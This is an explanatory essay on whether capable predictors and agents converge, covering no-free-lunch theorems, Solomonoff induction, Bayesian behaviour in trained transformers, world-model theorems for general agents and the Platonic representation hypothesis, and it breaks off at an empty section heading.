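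Even for general models, the tests could fail to show a real connection. Eclipses are so regular that most competent agents would score close to 100%, and if every agent gets the same score, the scores can't correlate with anything. Luck has a large effect on the results of economic forecasts, which would also weaken the correlation. If the true correlation between the two abilities is 0.9, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.95 for astronomy and 0.3 for economics, the observed correlation would be only $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.48. A tester could then find many agents that seem to predict one subject well and not the other, when most of the difference is noise.

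Whether we get such uneven agents depends largely on what developers want and what data they use. A bank that needs only economic forecasts may find a specialized agent cheaper to build and run. But a general agent that can run other programs could use software that calculates eclipses. It would predict both economies and eclipses well, even if the two methods had nothing in common.

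## Is there one best method of prediction?

An agent could use one program to forecast economies and another to forecast eclipses. If a single method were best for predicting everything, capable agents would have good reason to converge on it. Whether such a method exists depends mostly on what we assume about the world before seeing any data.

### When every future is equally likely

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who eats oatmeal every morning and uses the previous days to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting them. The table counts the mistakes that three of these rules make. All three predict T on the first day.

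| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 rules. This is because, whatever has happened so far, half of the histories still possible continue with T and half with N. So if all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem for prediction.

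If all histories are equally likely, whether each breakfast is tasty is like the flip of a fair coin. After 1,000 tasty bowls, the chance of another would still be 50%. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years and is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption absurd for real situations.

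Giving every binary sequence of a given length the same probability isn't neutral, because it means being almost certain in advance that there is no pattern to find. Fewer than one in a thousand of these sequences have a description more than 10 bits shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that giving equal probability to programs, instead of to what they produce, favours structure.

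Wolpert, who proved early versions of these theorems, replied that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify assigning equal probabilities, which seems right. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on probabilities, which is that any rule using only the data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves similar results for infinite binary sequences. In the simplest case, the sequences on which a method succeeds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it fails on too many to number this way. This doesn't tell us how often anyone will encounter the sequences on which it fails.

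### Weighing every program

Solomonoff's method, which he published in 1964, assumes only that some program generates the data. It considers every program whose output starts with the data so far, and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}, \qquad M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the data, $b$ is a possible next symbol and $U$ is the reference machine. The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unused bits added to the end.

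Suppose the data are 010101, and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The first has 32 times the weight of the second, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is a 1, the first program is permanently ruled out.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short argument that limits the number of mistakes. Let the true source be a program of $L$ bits, and suppose that the method always bets on the symbol it considers more likely. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2. After $m$ mistakes, the probability it gave to the whole sequence is therefore at most $2^{-m}$. But the true program fits all the data, so it always contributes $2^{-L}$ to the sum. Together,

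$$2^{-L} \le M(x) \le 2^{-m}, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le L.$$

The argument works for any program that generates the sequence, including the shortest, so the number of mistakes is at most the sequence's description length. If that length is 1,000 bits, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a billion predictions.

Mistakes are a poor measure when the source involves chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a predictor that knows this will be wrong on about 30% of tosses. Theorists therefore use *log loss*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses much more than any one of them. If a source $\mu$ has a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, then on every sequence

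$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of } \mu \;\le\; K(\mu).$$

If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.001 bits each.

If a computable source generates the data, two people who use this method with different reference machines will therefore come to agree, because both sets of predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The choice of machine can still delay this convergence. With the 50,000-bit interpreter from the earlier example, a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine could take 51,000 on the other. The difference matters little over a billion predictions, but for someone with 10,000 observations, the limit based on 51,000 bits guarantees nothing.

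Convergence is also slow in the sense that, as Leike notes, the method's confidence in the right next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. Sterkenburg points out that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never come to agree, although every computable source has zero probability of producing such a sequence.

The predictions converge because the method gives every computable source some weight, and any other positive weights would also work. Favouring short programs, as Occam's razor suggests, only makes the method learn simple sources sooner. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity.

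### What a computable predictor cannot learn

No computer can run Solomonoff's method. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence on which the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program computes the predictor's next prediction, outputs the opposite symbol, feeds that symbol to the predictor, and repeats this forever. Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, so it can't be one of these predictors. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise induction.

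We could approximate Solomonoff's method by running a limited number of programs for a limited time. But Sterkenburg objects that any approximation is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable source, and that two approximations need not converge on the same predictions. Every computable predictor also counts as an approximation to the method on some suitably chosen machine. So calling two capable systems approximations of it doesn't show that they have anything in common.

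Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers a more modest goal: a computable predictor that learns every sequence with a description of at most $n$ bits. Here a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that such predictors exist, but that each needs a description of about $n$ bits itself. The proof that it can't be much shorter has four steps:

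1. Let $p$ be a predictor that learns every sequence of up to $n$ bits.
2. Build the sequence $\omega$ that contradicts $p$ at every symbol. A program for $\omega$ needs only $p$ and a few extra instructions, so $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant.
3. Since $p$ never learns $\omega$, the description of $\omega$ must be longer than $n$ bits.
4. Therefore $K(p) > n - c$.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

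Legg also shows that the troublesome sequences are extremely slow to compute. If some program can reach the $n$th symbol of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps for every large enough $n$, then one short predictor learns the sequence. After seeing $n$ symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, and follows the first one that fits the data and has already produced the next symbol. A sequence that defeats it must therefore take at least $2^n$ steps for infinitely many $n$. For the 100th symbol, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, or 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second.

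The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a good predictor of economies or eclipses has to be complex. But the short predictor isn't practical as a universal method, because the number of steps it needs roughly quadruples with every new symbol. It is more useful to compare predictors with limited time, and Legg's proof partly extends to them. For any predictor, there is a sequence it never learns that takes only slightly more computation to generate than the predictions do. Such a sequence is more likely to come from an opponent than from nature. A rival with a copy of the predictor could produce one by always doing the opposite of what it predicts.

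Beyond a certain level, mathematicians can't even prove that a given predictor is powerful. If they could for some large $n$, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of up to $n$ bits, and then print that predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem. Legg estimates that this limit applies from an $n$ of roughly 1,000, and concludes that developing very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) likewise see no hope for an implementable algorithm that learns all computable data.

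### One method or many

These theorems allow for a method that works well in the domains that matter to us and fails elsewhere. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the pseudonymous blogger DragonGod asks whether a small class of algorithms could efficiently handle most real-world domains. According to the rival *ensemble* hypothesis, an agent can do well in many domains only by combining many narrow methods. "Compact" here means that the method isn't a collection of narrow ones, not that it has a short description. DragonGod doesn't count AIXI as compact, although it can be defined in a few lines.

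If the compact hypothesis is true, an agent that gets better at forecasting economies should usually get better at forecasting other things too, whereas under the ensemble hypothesis it has to learn each domain separately.

DragonGod leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people able to tell objects apart but not faces, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. DragonGod argues that a fully general method of recognising faces wouldn't narrow in this way.

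However, the evidence from babies is weak, because a general learner with limited capacity would also specialise in the faces it sees most often. DragonGod acknowledges that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. This suggests that different regions of the brain share a flexible way of learning. One commenter proposes a third possibility, in which a general process builds a specialised method for each kind of task. DragonGod replies that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe this, and that improving the general process would help an agent learn new domains faster without making it more accurate in all the domains it already knows.

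DragonGod also expects general methods to do better on sets of problems with more structure. The commenter doubts this, because a landscape that is flat except for a hundred tall spikes has plenty of structure, but an agent has to learn where each spike is to exploit it.

People who accept that a general process exists disagree about how much it explains. Some point out that a person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out sensible moves before playing, which seems to require a way of planning that can use any new concept. Others reply that such general methods are old, simple and slow, and that most human ability comes from knowledge accumulated through language and culture. Similarly, a universal Turing machine can run any program, but having one doesn't make the right program easy to find.

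Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account of learning fits the commenter's proposal well. They argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen for the problem. The algorithm can be general, and as good as possible relative to those hypotheses, even though no set of hypotheses suits every problem. One example is Bayesian updating, which AIXI uses to reweigh its hypotheses. An economist and an astronomer can both use it, starting from entirely different beliefs.

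### What trained networks converge on

Researchers can test whether neural networks learn to predict in this Bayesian way. If they choose how often each kind of task appears in training, they can calculate the best possible predictions and compare them with the network's. Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a new biased coin. If half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, then after ten heads in a row the best forecast for another head is 80%. If every bias from 0% to 100% is equally common, the same rule gives 92%, because it starts from different beliefs about the coin.

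An early test used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained these networks on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first, then converged on nearly the same behaviour.

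Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the two systems. They trained a separate network to translate the memory states of one system into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs. Each system could approximately simulate the other. Matching states alone are weak evidence, because untrained networks' states often matched about as well, but matching outputs are more convincing. The tasks were very simple, though. For example, an ideal predictor of coin flips needs to remember only the number of heads and tails.

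Newer experiments mostly use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A trained transformer can pick up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins that each had one of two biases, and another on coins that could have any bias. When both were tested on coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding ideal Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

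In a harder task, each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other, and the code linking symbols to pairs differed in every sequence. The table shows the extra loss after 1,024 symbols, compared with a predictor that knows the source exactly.

| Predictor | Extra loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Transformers with two layers | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
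| Transformers with eight layers and more training | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Ideal Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |

The small transformers did no better than a predictor that misses the hidden structure, while the larger ones came close to the optimum.

Feder and Urbanke then tested whether a transformer also fails in the same way as the Bayesian predictor. They trained it on pairs with a fixed code, then shuffled the code for the test. The Bayesian predictor kept relying on the old code and had an extra loss of 2.299 bits per symbol, compared with 2.309 for the transformer. More data would not have helped the Bayesian predictor, because none of its hypotheses included the new code. This is strong evidence that the transformer had learned assumptions suited to its training rather than a universal method like Solomonoff's.

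Two networks that train on the same family of tasks should converge on similar predictions if they have enough capacity and training, because only the ideal Bayesian predictions minimise the training loss. This reason to expect agreement doesn't apply if one network trains on market prices and the other on the positions of planets.

Networks also depart from the optimum in regular ways. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a transformer's estimates are very close to the ideal Bayesian ones on its training distribution. But when it sees a different amount of data than in training, its outputs fit a modified form of Bayesian updating that gives the evidence too much or too little weight. For example, it might treat 100 observations as if they were 50.

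More than one strategy can be reasonable even on a single family of tasks. A memorising predictor works out which of the training sources produced a sequence, while a generalising one estimates the source from the sequence itself. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal versions of both on sequences from the training sources. The generalising predictor matches the best memorising one only when sequences reach about 10,000 symbols. On a new source, none of the memorising predictor's hypotheses would be correct. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models transformers as a weighted mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor. With three fitted parameters, this mixture accounts for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on a linear regression task.

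A network's design also affects its predictions. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers learned to make almost exactly the ideal Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks. It divides Bayesian inference into three operations: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs as the hidden situation changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. Transformers could perform all three, but other designs could perform only some. Networks of different designs may therefore make the same predictions on one task and different ones on another.

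Nobody can run the same comparison on a full-sized language model, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the text it learned from.

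## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Researchers trained the networks in those experiments to predict, so it is not surprising that the networks learned to. Many agents learn only which actions work. They never have to make an explicit prediction, but they may still need to know what their actions will do.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In this section, a *world model* is information from which someone could predict the effects of an agent's actions. An agent can have this information without containing anything like a map or a simulator.

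### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt to prove that models are necessary came from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their regulator tries to keep outcomes steady while the rest of a system varies, like a control tower dealing with aircraft in different positions. The outcome $z$ depends on the regulator's action $r$ and the state of the system $s$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy:

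$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

Suppose the regulator's actions in some state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall. For example, moving from 50:50 to 60:40 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the state, $r = h(s)$, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

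But a function can ignore its input. Imagine a regulator that controls the lamp in a windowless cellar, where the state is the weather and the outcome is how bright the cellar is. A switch stuck on gives the outcome an entropy of 0 and is as simple as a regulator can be, so it counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't mean good results, since a control tower that made every plane crash would have perfectly predictable outcomes.

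The paper has been influential anyway, with over 1,700 citations according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that agents need internal models, even though a system can meet the theorem's definition of having a model without using one.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem by adding a memory and a variety of tasks. The regulator first receives some data and stores a summary. Later it learns which task it faces and has to act using only the summary and that information. Suppose a sailor reads the weather instruments in the morning, writes a short note, and in the afternoon has to bet on rain using only the note. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only needs to say whether rain is more likely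 than not, but if the bet could be at any odds, the note has to record the probability.

Wentworth proves that if the tasks are varied enough, the best summary that uses as little storage as possible contains the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data, and nothing else. The tasks are varied enough if, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities, at least one task calls for a different action. This is a much better definition of a model, because a summary that stayed the same whatever the data would not qualify. The summary can still encode the probabilities in any form.

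### Coping with changes in the environment

An agent with only one task may also need a model if its environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes must have learned what causes what.

Suppose an agent reads a barometer and decides whether to cancel a boat trip. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the reading is a good guide. If someone jams the needle at "low", an agent that relies on the correlation will cancel every trip, but one that knows the cause will ignore the needle. If low readings caused storms, the right response would be to keep cancelling. We can therefore learn about the direction of causation from how the agent responds to the jammed needle.

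Richens and Everitt consider changes that set a variable to a fixed value or alter it by a simple rule. They choose between such changes at random, vary the probability of each, and find the point at which the agent's best decision switches. If the agent always makes the best decision, these switching points determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect its results, except in rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent falls slightly short of the best result, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out nearly optimal decisions.

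The theorem assumes that the agent adapts its policy correctly to each change, as if someone had told it what had changed. It also applies only when the agent's decision can't affect the environment, just as cancelling a boat trip doesn't affect the weather, so it leaves out most of what agents do.

### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that do affect their environment. They respond partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations.

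The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The *transition probability* $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, if a maintenance robot has to either complete a repair in six steps or find an engineer and report the fault, its goal has a depth of 6.

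The agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

To see how such an agent reveals a transition probability, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability $p$. The researchers can give the agent a choice between two sequences:

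- Press the red button, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening at most $k$ times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening more than $k$ times.

The agent has to choose a button before it pulls the lever. If $p = 0.7$, the chance that the door opens at most 6 times is 35%, and the chance that it opens at most 7 times is 62%. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every $k$ up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The researchers try each value of $k$, see that the agent switches at 7, and estimate $p$ as 7/10. They don't need to look inside the agent or watch it pull the lever.

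Ten pulls give only a rough estimate, because any $p$ between about 0.65 and 0.74 leads to the same switch. More pulls give a better estimate but make the goal deeper. Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for pulling the lever and one for the result, and the first button adds one more, so a goal with $N$ pulls has a depth of $2N + 1$.

An imperfect agent can choose the less likely option only when the two are close. With $\delta = 0.1$, this means that both have a probability between about 47% and 53%. Theorem 1 turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate $\hat P$:

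$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives some examples.

| True probability | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.002 |

The third row shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. In the last row, the maximum error is about twice the true probability, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet the requirement.

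These limits are often much larger than the actual errors. In the second row, the agent makes 250 attempts, and the only possible switching points are 124, 125 and 126. The estimate is therefore off by at most 0.004, well below the limit of 0.033. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, Richens and colleagues also prove a tighter limit, which shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

Theorem 2 covers *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices don't narrow the possible range of any single transition probability. If two levers open a door equally often, either choice is optimal, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. An observer can still learn something from the agent's choices, such as which of two levers is better, but can't simulate the environment from such comparisons.

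An agent with only one goal may also know very little about its environment, even if it looks further ahead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about the environment, if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. In each state, every action is then equally likely to be the best, so with $m$ actions the policy conveys $\log_2 m$ bits per state. For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. Only success at a wide range of goals therefore forces an agent to have a detailed model.

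### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, each trained on different data. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
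|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of 50, probably because by then the errors came mainly from what the agents had failed to learn.

The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth and every amount of experience. Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about such agents, because its limit on the model's error becomes infinite when $\delta = 1$. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agents did well on average.

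However, these agents had a built-in model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan, and the method then recovered those estimates from the agent's choices alone. This is a good test of the method because the result can be checked against a known model, but it is not evidence that agents without a built-in model also acquire one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents with a low average failure rate, which helps explain the result. The upper bound on the average error has one main part that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another that is proportional to the average failure rate. Deeper goals can't remove the second part, so an agent that does well on average could still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

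### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could choose between the buttons by tossing a coin, which always achieves at least half of the best success rate and reveals nothing about the lever.

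Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The agent chooses between two specific sequences, such as the door opening three times in a row or staying shut once, instead of counting how often the door opens. If $p = 0.7$, these have probabilities of 34% and 30%, so a perfect agent chooses the first. If the first sequence requires four openings in a row, its probability falls to 24%, and the agent switches to the second. These two choices place $p$ between about 0.68 and 0.72.

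The result for hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so choosing the right button and then moving at random is an optimal strategy. The agent may achieve the goal without detecting that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if every state looks the same and the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the transition probabilities.

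Nayebi's approach to hidden states is more informative because it tests predictions about what the agent will observe. Suppose two identical-looking corridors lead to different rooms. An agent that doesn't remember which corridor it entered has to make the same prediction in both, so it will do badly in at least one. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low average failure rate must usually remember such differences if the tests depend on them.

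### Common content and common method

Now suppose that two agents in the same environment both meet the conditions of Theorem 1, although their designers used completely different principles. If the models recovered from them, $\hat P_A$ and $\hat P_B$, are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then

$$|\hat P_A - \hat P_B| \le |\hat P_A - P| + |P - \hat P_B| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

For a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 501, the two models can differ by at most 0.067. This is a form of convergence that doesn't depend on the agents' design or training.

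The agents agree because both are close to the truth about the same environment. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that pursue goals well according to their own beliefs, which may be false. The same method then recovers those beliefs, and two such agents need not agree.

How much knowledge capable agents share also depends on what they can do. An agent that knows how each action affects the combined chances of smoke and fire can pursue any goal involving them, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. To cope with a new smoke machine, it also needs to know that fire causes smoke. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

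Two agents can encode the same model of the world but choose their actions in different ways. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it returns the same model for any two agents that make the same choices, even if one simulates the results of each option and the other looks up a stored answer. Similarly, a complete list of the distances between towns contains enough information to draw a map of them (or its mirror image), but someone who owns the list may never have drawn one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

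Wentworth's and Nayebi's results come closer to a claim about method, because they restrict what an agent can keep in memory. Nayebi proves that if two agents store no more than they need and their failure rates approach zero, they must distinguish between the same situations. Each can still encode these distinctions in its own way, and the result covers only distinctions that the goals test. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks store their knowledge in similar forms, and whether they plan with it.

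### Is the required competence realistic?

Theorem 1 requires the agent to do well on some unusual goals. Suppose an agent believes that a lever works 52% of the time, when it actually works 50% of the time. If the agent has to choose whether to aim for the lever working at most 129 times in 250 attempts or more than 129 times, it will choose "more than 129". It will then achieve its goal 28% of the time, while the other choice would have succeeded 72% of the time. This small error is enough to violate the theorem's requirement for $\delta = 0.1$.

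The goals in the proof therefore test knowledge of the transition probabilities almost directly, so unsurprisingly an agent needs to know these probabilities to succeed. Most ordinary jobs don't depend on differences as small as the one between 129 successes and 130, and a robot could be excellent at cleaning houses without being able to choose correctly between the two.

Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets of tasks would probably work too. They also suggest that evolution could have produced world models in this way, since an animal that risks death can't rely on repeated attempts. This is plausible, but it requires that animals faced tasks as demanding as those in the proof, which nobody has shown.

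The theorem also implies that no agent can meet its conditions in an environment too complicated to learn, as real economies may be. Two agents could both forecast an economy better than any person and still be too inaccurate for the theorem to guarantee that they agree.

Some developers draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem than it supports. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces a language model trained to simulate environments for other agents, cites the theorem as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". This is correct if "world model" means information encoded in a policy. But the theorem isn't a reason to build a separate simulator, because an agent trained only to act would also have to encode this information if it became capable enough.

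A lookup table shows that an agent can contain information about its environment without using it to calculate predictions. For 20 states, 5 actions and 250 attempts, the proof uses about 500,000 choices between two buttons. A phone could easily store the answers, along with a few hundred entries for finding the way back to each state. An agent that only looked up its next action in this table would pass every test in the proof, and the researchers could recover an accurate model from it. Whoever filled in the table would have needed to know the environment.

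However, no table could cover every goal in the theorem. A single sub-goal can refer to any set of state–action pairs, and with 20 states and 5 actions there are about $10^{30}$ such sets. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* similarly argues that an infinite lookup table could imitate any agent, but real systems have limited memory. An agent that can pursue all these goals has to compute most of its actions as it needs them, and storing 2,000 transition probabilities is one compact way to make this possible. This is a better argument than Theorem 1 for expecting agents to have a model they can use. But it depends on limited memory as well as competence, and it does not explain how agents get from the probabilities to an action.

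## Do separately trained systems form the same representations?

Two agents can know the same facts about their environment but store them in different forms. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. Researchers can record these lists and check whether separately trained networks converge on similar representations.

### Comparing two networks

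To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check which inputs each network represents with similar numbers. They can't compare the numbers directly across networks, because one network may use 500 numbers per input and another 4,000, and even two networks of the same design can hold the same information in a different order.

Suppose two networks process pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. The table shows the distances between the representations.

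| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 5 |
| Cat and truck | 8 | 9 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 2 |
| Dog and truck | 7 | 6 |
| Car and truck | 2 | 4 |

In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog and the truck's is the car. But the dog is nearest to the cat in A and to the car in B, and the car is nearest to the truck in A and to the dog in B. The networks agree on two inputs out of four, so they score 0.5. With $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours for each, the score is

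$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in network A. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average. That is 1/3 here, so a score of 0.5 on four inputs means very little.

Other measures use all the distances at once. If we rank the six distances from shortest to longest in each network, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83, so the networks look much more alike by this measure.

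*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge a claim of convergence until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences they are ignoring. For example, if we ignore every difference that a reversible linear transformation could remove, two networks will almost always count as identical when each uses at least as many numbers to represent an input as there are inputs.

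### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and text are like two shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations.

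Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, while small networks end up with different approximations. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit their data, which narrows the options further. The argument about tasks resembles the theorem of Richens and colleagues on agents with many goals, but that theorem concerns what an agent has learned, not how the agent represents it.

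Part of the original evidence came from 78 vision models. Those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar, even though it had learned only from text.

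The agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, based on 1,024 pictures and the ten nearest neighbours of each. On average, only one or two of a picture's ten neighbours matched, although chance would give a score of about 0.01.

### Correcting for size

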